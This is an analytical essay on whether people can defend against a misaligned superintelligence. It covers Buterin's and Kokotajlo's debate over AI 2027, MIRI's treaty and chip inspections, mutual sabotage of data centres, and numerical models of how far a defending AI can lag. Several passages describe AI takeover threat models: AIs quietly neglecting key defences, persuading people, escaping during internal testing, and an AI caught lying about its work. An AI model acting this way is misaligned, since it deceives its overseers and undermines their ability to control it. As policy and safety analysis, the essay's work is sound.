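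If a project needs T days of thinking at human speed and W days of physical work, an AI that thinks s times faster finishes it in T/s + W days. However large s becomes, the total never falls below W. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. This limit matters for defence because 100 days may be long enough for somebody to notice the laboratory.

However, a fast thinker can choose a project with a smaller W. Suppose the AI does 10,000 days of thinking, which takes it one day, and finds a plan that needs five days of physical work instead of 100. It then finishes in six days. No person would spend 27 years planning to save 95 days of work, but the AI can save them with one day of planning. How far W can shrink depends on what the 100 days were for. Planning can remove idle time and wasted steps, but it can't always replace an experiment whose result nobody knows.

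Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A better designer might have spotted that mistake by reasoning alone, but no designer could work out all the side effects of a new drug that way.

The AI could also order parts from existing factories and hire people who didn't know whom they were working for. More crews would speed up work that divides easily, but they wouldn't make a laboratory culture that takes three weeks to grow ready any sooner. An attack carried out entirely through software would require almost no physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption may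 therefore protect jobs without protecting anyone from attack. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools.

Defenders also face the bottleneck, often in a worse form, because they have to deploy their defences nearly everywhere. Suppose a country wants air filters in ten million buildings and has 10,000 crews that can each fit out two buildings a day. The job takes 500 days, even if an AI designed the filter in a minute. The defenders' main advantage is that they can start years before an attacker exists. They also don't need to protect every building, since an epidemic dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

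### Buterin's reply to a story of defeat

"AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

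In the scenario, the AI infects most people with a quiet biological weapon before triggering it. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate infection alerts by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so these measures would bring that number down to about one or less.

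But an attacker would look for a disease that the sensors miss. Such a disease would remove the factor of 3 and leave a factor of 6. If it were as contagious as measles, it would again spread, and each case would cause two or three more. Buterin's answer is to monitor the air for unfamiliar genetic sequences as well as known ones. His figures are rough guesses about technologies then under development, so they show only that the attack could fail.

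He doesn't promise an easy victory, and thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if there were a high chance of even partial failure. This deterrent would be weaker against an AI that expected its makers to shut it down next week, since it would have little to lose.

Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without all being controlled by the misaligned AI. That AI must be unable to hack all of their defences at once. It must also not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

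He is unusually hopeful about defending against hacking. He concedes that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws, but argues that if everyone had one, developers would find the flaws before releasing their software. He wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and checks what they are told, to help them resist persuasion. In a short takeoff, equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough. Each would have a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" to help them against the persuader.

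Much of Buterin's defence relies on AIs whose power is comparable to the attacker's, such as an analyser only slightly weaker than it or the second-strongest AI in the world. That part supports the claim that people need an AI of comparable power on their side, though he rejects the further idea that the defender must be the strongest AI, or a single one. Filters and secure code are better evidence that people can defend themselves without such an AI. People might need advanced AI to develop these tools, but afterwards the tools work without anyone having to outthink the attacker, unless it finds a way around them.

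### Kokotajlo's answer

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied point by point and conceded much. He expects real events to be messier than the clean strike in the scenario. He agrees that defenders could foil any particular attack if they prepared for it, and that they would have more opportunity to do so if AI progressed more slowly. He also doubts that building one dominant AI is the only option, and would prefer international coordination.

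But Kokotajlo sees no contradiction in a world that has cured cancer and can't defend itself. In his scenario, the leading companies absorb, join with or crush their rivals in 2028. Nearly all the new technology then comes from misaligned AIs, which would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans. No company could supply Buterin's loyal analyser, because in that ending nobody works out in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo adds that surviving the first attack would not be enough to win. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China.

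Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought such sabotage might expose the AIs. A company's staff could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. An excellent idea missing from the AI's list would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that the AIs could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that mattered. He thought some employees would become suspicious but would struggle to convince the rest.

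The two also disagreed about physical bottlenecks. Davidson thought defenders could be six months behind and still succeed, because both a takeover and the building of defences would take years. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too much, since the stronger AI might think of a plan that the defenders had missed.

Kokotajlo's answer is convincing once misaligned AIs control the leading companies and have the government's trust, but weaker against defences that people install before then. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario setting out who would build the defences and when, and predicted that Buterin would find it difficult. Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt, asking why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots.

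### The forecasts of 2025 and the record of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement began. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor propose won't matter.

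By the autumn of 2026 neither side had clearly won. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an essay, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had given agents questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. In September, however, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Growth at that rate is hard to call gradual, although people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

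Buterin's assumption about the speed of AI progress has held up less well. He wrote that the length of task an AI can complete alone was doubling about every seven months, and at that rate would reach a whole human career in the mid-2030s. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Several later estimates are about four months, which would move the date to around 2030. Buterin said that his arguments become stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, so a faster trend weakens them.

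Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This counts against the idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It doesn't settle the narrower prediction, because many people give to charity willingly, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had made about an earlier test.

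Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change has fared better. The journalist Derek Thompson, who is more worried than they are about AI's dangers, agreed with it in 2026, citing average economic growth and unemployment below 5 per cent. In their reply that May, they wrote that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. That supports Buterin's hope that others can keep up with the leader, though attackers can use the public models too.

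Narayanan and Kapoor's most encouraging precedent for defence is automated bug-finding programs, which have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more than attackers did, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. The internet's early years were rougher, and fifteen-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor think schools, hospitals and power grids now face a similar, real risk. Protecting them would take new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and they concede that the US federal government is not known for being good at this.

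## The case for prevention because no defender can be relied on

People who expect to lose to a misaligned superintelligence can conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, even a friendly one meant to defend us, because the friendly one would come from the same companies and methods as the hostile one. MIRI, where the idea of the pivotal act comes from, now argues against building one.

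*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can be trusted to build the defender. Engineers don't write an AI's behaviour line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can adjust those by hand to give the AI a particular goal. Developers can't yet stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, though that should be far easier than making a superintelligence loyal. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, compares AI to psychopaths, some of whom know exactly how they are supposed to behave, and behave that way when it suits them, but don't care.

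Scher and colleagues argue against relying on early AIs to solve alignment, because AIs weak enough to be safe may not manage it and more capable ones bring back the danger. They call the plan "an irresponsible gamble", though they concede that it might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now.

They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so they don't claim to be certain that alignment will fail. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are only opinions, and a halt that led to war would carry its own risk. But if the argument is right, anyone who wants to build the defender has to show that it would almost certainly stay loyal.

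### MIRI's change of strategy

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that one group with enough talent and money had better prospects than any attempt at worldwide political change. MIRI has since adopted the opposite view. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) dates the change to mid-2023. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI changed its view because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to stop work on the most advanced AI for a very long time.

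MIRI's later statements were blunter. A month after the newsletter, Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave the objective as "Shut it Down" and wrote that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would be enough. That December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the research. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in their 2025 book, whose website has a draft treaty. These proposals go much further than the slower pace that some heads of AI companies called for in 2026.

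MIRI has kept most of the argument for pivotal acts. It still holds that somebody has to stop all dangerous projects, but it no longer expects anyone to have an aligned AI that could help, which leaves governments to stop them.

### What the treaty would forbid

States that signed MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would promise not to build a superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft restricts the training and chips used to build one. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations and chips by comparison with NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip.

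| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without notice |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed after a report to an international agency, which may watch and pause it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations, or further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Keeping chips worth more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |
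| Research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips or new kinds of AI | Monitored or banned |

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted computing power, and by 2025 about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had used more than ten times the limit. People could go on using such models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale without a special exception.

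The limits on chips reinforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would have to run at full speed for two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is of little use for an illegal training run.

Better training methods would undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and the same sixteen chips could train it in a week. This is why the drafters want to restrict research as well, although Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea".

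### How inspectors would check

New chips are the easiest to monitor. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that NVIDIA designs and TSMC manufactures most AI chips, and that only ASML makes the machines TSMC's factories need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. There they could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the operators had described it honestly. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to shut the chips down.

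Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Each state would have 120 days to register its clusters, and intelligence agencies would look for the rest through sales records, electricity use and informers. To monitor research, inspectors would interview AI researchers and keep track of where they worked, which Scher and colleagues consider practical because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. A country with a suspected secret site would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

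In the draft on the book's website, a council of 15 states approves surprise inspections by majority vote, while in Scher and colleagues' draft the council starts with only the United States and China and, according to MIRI, acts unanimously. Two members can adapt the rules faster than fifteen, but unanimity seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the agreement also commits both countries to using.

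If any state tried to build a superintelligence, whether or not it had signed the agreement, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large computing clusters, and the remaining members could still use these measures against it.

### Aguirre's gates

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Aguirre also wants governments to prevent superintelligence, but he would allow much more computing. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's. It would also limit how fast an AI may run to 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do.

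Aguirre admits that a ceiling this high might not prevent a dangerous AGI, so he also proposes laws aimed at AIs that are highly capable, act on their own and can do almost anything. The strictest rules would not apply to a self-driving car, which acts on its own but can only drive. A company whose AI had all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove carelessness, and its executives might face criminal charges. Aguirre hopes that companies would then build safer tools instead. Lawsuits cannot remedy extinction, and he treats liability as a stopgap until governments can license powerful AIs and refuse unsafe ones.

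Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its electronic licence, or could connect only to other chips on an approved list. He thinks current chips already have the features needed for a first version, and that only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic because, if inspectors don't know where a chip is, its owner can decline to install the update that adds these controls. They therefore want people on site first.

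### Sabotage instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival states might hold one another back without signing an agreement. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Suppose the United States started a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. China would have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeded, because it would be in danger if the United States lost control of the AI and at the mercy of the United States if it didn't. The United States would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Governments would start with espionage and could move on to secretly sabotaging training runs, then to open cyberattacks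 on power and cooling, and finally to missiles. Putting a data centre underground would not help much, because it would take three to five times as long to build and saboteurs could strike in the meantime.

The plan needs no aligned AI because its target is a staffed data center that has not yet produced a superintelligence, and states already know how to attack data centers. Those states don't have to believe in misalignment either, since fear of a dominant rival is enough reason to act. This is an advantage over MIRI's treaty, which depends on governments taking the danger of extinction seriously.

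Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification would be "toothless". The second objection hardly applies to MIRI's drafts, which are mostly about verification and allow the use of force. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, partly so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

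Barnett and Scher doubt that it would be stable even that long. It works only if states can see into one another's projects, so security at AI companies would have to keep terrorists out while still letting foreign spies in. The spies would also have to recognise the dangerous moment, which is difficult if the same data centre is used both to serve customers and to design the next AI. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as useful cover for secret sabotage, but a government that blames its own engineers for the failure will not be deterred from trying again.

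The attacks could also escalate. In the chapter of Keep the Future Human on where the race leads, Aguirre argues that they would stop only when the parties could no longer race or no longer attack. He expects that to mean a catastrophic war, since each party would think its survival was at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the risk by having states announce in advance what they would do at each stage and build data centres far from cities. The distance from cities might save many lives in a limited strike, but a nuclear power could still treat the strike as the start of a war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under a halt, though these are their own judgements and they favour a halt.

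### One defector

A halt has to hold everywhere for as long as alignment remains unsolved, and one successful cheat could undo it. Scher and colleagues think if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They reply that cheating on the necessary scale is hard to hide. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. This is convincing for large sites and current methods, but less so for chips sold before the treaty, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some. Aguirre acknowledges, as do Scher and colleagues, that inspectors would also have to find smaller and smaller clusters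 as chips and methods improve.

An open breach could be faster than a secret one. A state that expelled the inspectors from a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s and ran the chips at half their capacity could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in 23 days. That might not produce a superintelligence, especially after years without new research, but other governments would have only about three weeks to agree on a response. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but people would also lose the safe uses of AI.

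Fear should keep some governments from breaking a treaty that bans superintelligence. A state that secretly built a misaligned superintelligence would die with everyone else, rather than gain a weapon as it would by secretly building a nuclear bomb. A leader who believed this would have no reason to cheat. The danger comes from leaders who think their own scientists can align a superintelligence, so the treaty has to restrain the government most confident that it can.

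Waiting makes prevention harder. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AIs can automate AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use AIs as well as how they train them. According to Anthropic, Claude already leads part of the company's AI research, so there may not be much time left.

Inspectors who track researchers and chips could also serve a repressive government. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of it.

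### Whether a halt is a pivotal process

An enforced halt fits Critch's description of a pivotal process well. Legislatures would pass the laws, chip makers would keep the records, and each government would police its own territory. MIRI also suggests reaching a halt in stages. The United States and China would first start counting their chips and promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Later they would warn each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits and bring in other countries.

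Yudkowsky had asked Critch who would do the monitoring and what violence they would use against countries that refused. The draft treaty addresses both questions, and its enforcement measures include military strikes. If two superpowers destroyed a data centre in a country that never signed, that country might see little difference between this process and a pivotal act.

A halt alone would not be pivotal by Yudkowsky's original standard, because it delays superintelligence without making it safer. Barnett and Scher themselves list "not a complete strategy" among a halt's drawbacks. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked. An internationally monitored project could then cautiously develop more powerful AI. Its members would still have to decide whether to trust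 the AI they built, but they would no longer be racing anyone.

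## How far behind a defending AI can be and still succeed

If a halt fails or never begins, people will have to defend themselves with whatever AI they have, which may be less capable than the attacker. When Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed *AI 2027* (2025), the scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, they disagreed about whether defenders could succeed with AI six months behind the attacker.

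A six-month lag can mean a modest or an enormous difference in ability, depending on how fast AI is improving. The defender's prospects also depend on how many more chips, people and machines it has, and on how much harder it is to defend than to attack. Simple models can illustrate how these factors combine, but their numbers are invented, so they can't forecast a real conflict.

### From months to multiples

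If the ability of the best AI doubles every T months and the defending AI follows the same path L months later, the attacker is 2^(L/T) times as able as the defender. When T is 4, a lag of four months makes the attacker twice as able, six months 2.8 times, and twelve months 8 times. If ability doubles every month, the six-month lag that Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about makes the attacker 64 times as able.

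By several recent estimates, the length of task an AI can complete alone doubles about every four months, so four months is a realistic value of T for that measure. But an AI that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The extra length might let it finish a kind of attack that the weaker AI can't carry out at all, or it might make little difference.

If ability doubles every four months, a defender four months behind always has half the attacker's ability and can plan for that. The gap grows if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times (4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on) add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, and the first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Ability has then doubled about 15.3 times by month 32 and about 21.9 times by month 36.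 At month 36, a defender four months behind is therefore about 6.6 doublings behind, and the attacker has about 96 times its ability.

| Month | How many times as able the attacker is, if the defender is four months behind |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 9 |
| 36 | 96 |
| 38 | about 1,400 |

At month 36, a defender would have to be less than two weeks behind to have even half the attacker's ability. A government that judged a four-month lag acceptable in the first year would be badly wrong to accept the same lag in the third.

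Taken literally, this model implies infinite ability at month 40, which is impossible. A note in the online edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives the example of AI making research 100 times faster. The cost of training an AI of a given ability might then halve 5 to 10 times within weeks or months before progress levelled off. If the attacker reaches such a plateau, a defender four months behind can catch up four months later. But ten halvings would cut the training cost by a factor of about 1,000, and the defender would have to survive until it caught up.

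### The gaps in 2026

The best public evidence on lags compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

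How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test and on how people measure the lag. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, looked up when a closed model had first matched each open one. In June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, which a closed model had done 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that.

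Leading companies are closer to one another. The median model has held first place on Epoch's index for about seven weeks. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of only 1.3 in seven weeks, though the next leading model may come from the same company. AI Futures Project also assumes a smaller gap in its newer scenario. In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined the leader's competitors three to nine months behind. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

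These figures are encouraging for anyone who hopes to defend with the second-best AI. If the defender is four months behind and ability doubles every four months, the defender has half the attacker's ability, and people may well be able to make up for that with greater resources. However, the figures cover only models that companies have released. An AI that escaped during internal testing could be well ahead of any model on a public index, and rival companies' unreleased models might or might not be close behind it.

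### Numbers against quality

The number of weaker systems needed to match a stronger one depends on how they fight. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two cases. In the first, every unit can attack any enemy unit, as when soldiers with rifles face each other across open ground. In the second, units fight one on one, as in a narrow pass where most of the larger army has to wait its turn.

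Suppose A attackers, each with q times the quality of a defender, face D defenders on open ground. The attackers lose units at a rate proportional to D, and the defenders at a rate proportional to q × A. The quantity qA² − D² therefore stays constant throughout the fight, and the sides are evenly matched when D = √q × A. This is the *square law*. Numbers matter so much because a larger force does more damage and also spreads its losses over more units. If q is 8, the defenders need about 2.8 times as many units as the attackers to match them. In the narrow pass, strength is simply quality times number (the *linear law*), so they need 8 times as many.

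For example, suppose 300 defenders face 100 attackers, each 8 times as effective as a defender. Under the square law, the defenders win with 100 left, since 300² − 8 × 100² = 100². Under the linear law, all the defenders die and about 62 attackers survive.

From these laws, we can calculate how far behind a defender with more units can be and still break even. If ability doubles every T months and the defender has r times as many units as its opponent, the break-even lag is T × log₂ r months under the linear law and twice that under the square law. If ability doubles every four months and the defender has five times as many units, it can be about nine months behind under the linear law and nineteen under the square law. If ability doubles every month, these figures fall to a little over two months and a little under five.

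The linear law is probably the safer assumption for work that many copies can share, such as searching rented machines for a hidden AI. *AI 2027* applies a similar rule to AI research, so a secret data centre with 5 per cent of the usual computing power makes progress about 5 per cent as fast.

Neither law applies when the sides don't wear each other down. If the attacker needs only one successful strike, the defender's remaining units don't matter. If the defender can't find the attacker, its extra units have no target. Unlike an army that loses soldiers, an AI that loses a thousand copies can start a thousand more if it still has its weights and enough machines. Some problems also can't be divided among copies. A million copies of a weaker AI may do no better than one at securing a power station's software if they all overlook the same flaw.

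### When attack is cheaper than defence

A defending AI may need far fewer or far more resources than its attacker, depending on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) discusses a standard example in which a state has to spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence. The defender in that example needs only a third of what the attacker spends. If cancelling each million spent on attack took $10 million instead, the defender would need ten times what the attacker spends.

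The formula for the lag can also include the balance between attack and defense. Suppose the defender has r times the attacker's resources and needs b units to cancel one unit of attack, and that ability multiplies resources as in the linear law. The defender can then succeed with a lag of up to T × log₂(r/b), where T is the time ability takes to double. The table assumes that T is four months.

| Cost of cancelling one unit of attack | Defender has equal resources | Defender has five times the resources |
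|---|---|---|
| One third | Can be 6 months behind | Can be 16 months behind |
| 1 | Must be level | Can be 9 months behind |
| 3 | Must be 6 months ahead | Can be 3 months behind |
| 10 | Must be 13 months ahead | Must be 4 months ahead |

On these assumptions, the claim that people need an AI of comparable power is right only in the middle rows of the table. A much weaker AI is enough if defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, but if the reverse is true, an equal AI loses, and even one with five times the resources may lose. Nobody knows how the resources needed for defence and attack would compare in a conflict between superintelligences, and the ratio would differ from one kind of attack to another. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a page by a group that campaigns against building such systems, points out that a virus copies itself while people have to manufacture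 and distribute a vaccine. Since the attacker chooses how to attack, the defender should plan for the worst row that applies to it.

The resources a defender needs relative to the attacker also change as both sides invest more. In one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, an army tries to break through a border. Suppose there are ten places to cross, at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each, and the attacking army loses two soldiers for every defending soldier it overcomes. The defending army doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly.

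If both armies have 2,000 soldiers, the defender has 200 at each crossing. The attacker sends 1,000 to each of two crossings, loses 400 at each, and gets 1,200 through. If both armies have 5,000 soldiers, the defender has 500 at each crossing. The attacker can now send full groups of 1,000 to five crossings, but it loses all of them. Equal increases in spending therefore help the attacker exploit gaps at first, and later help the defender close them.

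Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for *zero-days*, software flaws that the defenders don't know about. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds some at random. If both find 10, the attacker has on average 9 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if both find 50, but falls back to 9 if both find 90. If the defender finds all 100, the attacker has none, however capable it is. A defender with a quarter of the attacker's ability that has found only 20 flaws while the attacker has found 80 is very vulnerable, because on average 64 of those 80 are still open. With enough time, though, the same defender could find and repair every flaw before the attacker arrived, and its lower ability would no longer matter.

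This is the best case for a defender that is far behind, and it supports the advice to secure computers early, but it rests on assumptions that might not hold against a superintelligence. In the model, both sides search the same 100 flaws, but a much cleverer attacker might recognise kinds of flaw that the defender can't see. If there are 20 of those, the defender can finish its whole list and still leave 20 ways in, and the attacker may need only one. The model also has no new flaws appearing during the search, while real companies keep releasing new software. Finding a flaw also doesn't close it, and PauseAI notes that it can take months for all users to install a repair.

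Garfinkel and Dafoe think that more spending by both sides might eventually favour the defender against drone swarms but probably not against missiles, so a country can't assume this will happen.

### Chess without a knight or a queen

Chess provides data on how much extra material makes up for weaker play. Playing strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. That is about 0.09 for a gap of 400 points and 0.01 for a gap of 800. The best engines are so much stronger than the best humans that an even game isn't close, so people who want a close game have the engine start without one of its pieces.

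Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two early matches played by Leela, the project's free chess engine. In March 2024, grandmaster David Navara beat it 7–3 when it started without a knight. Its developers then gave it a network trained for such handicaps, and in December it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, 9.5–4.5. The opponents were different and the matches were short, but the swing suggests that a margin that is safe against one version may not be safe against the next.

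Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the engine on his home computers, reported two results from January 2025 in a forum discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Another forum member, Father (2025), quotes Kaufman's report of the engine's match against Levy Rozman, an international master (the title below grandmaster). Kaufman also reported Hikaru Nakamura's two results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The last two rows are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

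| Date | Human | Piece the engine lacked | Human's starting time per game | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes | 0.5–8.5 |
| March 2025 | Levy Rozman | Queen | 5 minutes | 3–2 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes | 4.5–9.5 |
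| November 2025 | 17 club players and masters | Rook | 90 minutes | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes | 20–14 |

Xiong was the only player to finish ahead in the 2026 challenge, which several other grandmasters also tried. Starting without a queen is usually too large a handicap for the engine if the human has a few minutes. But with only one minute for the whole game and no extra time per move, the engine without its queen had won 338 games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against very highly rated online players by January 2025.

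Thinking time matters about as much as material. Caruana, second in the world rankings, lost badly in fast games, while Benjamin, a much lower-rated grandmaster, narrowly won when he had an hour. After the Jerusalem event, Kaufman estimated that strong players facing an engine without a rook gained about 600 Elo points by playing slowly instead of fast. In an even game, a player 600 points weaker would score about 3 per cent. He thinks a strong grandmaster and an engine without a knight are about equal at the slow pace, even though the engine takes only a second or two per move.

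Players also needed to use their advantage almost perfectly. In Jerusalem nobody won with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as judged by another engine, and some lost with more than 90. The humans who won simplified the position until their extra rook decided the game, while the engine complicated it. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in handicap games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating tension, even if that means giving up more pieces. A defender with far more resources might likewise benefit from keeping its systems simple and avoiding contests in which one mistake could be fatal.

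But chess has fixed rules that wouldn't bind a real attacker. An engine that starts without a knight can't get it back or add new pieces, while an AI could gain resources during the conflict. Chess players can also learn from defeat. Xiong had a losing score on his first day and finished ahead after 34 games. People might not survive a first defeat by a misaligned AI, so they couldn't count on learning this way.

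Some differences favour the defender. People facing a rogue AI could have an advantage far greater than a queen, and they could cut off its power. The results also come from humans playing against a machine, whereas the defender would probably be a machine too. A reply in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) suggests that the engine's style works very well against humans, who eventually fall for a trick, but probably less well against other engines. A weaker AI that never gets tired or runs short of time might need a much smaller head start than Nakamura did.

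### A stronger aligned AI against a weaker misaligned one

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the most detailed scenario with two superintelligences on opposite sides. In autumn 2027, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that makes the company's AI research 70 times as fast as it would be without AI. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying about its work, and OpenBrain shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but makes research only 20 times as fast.

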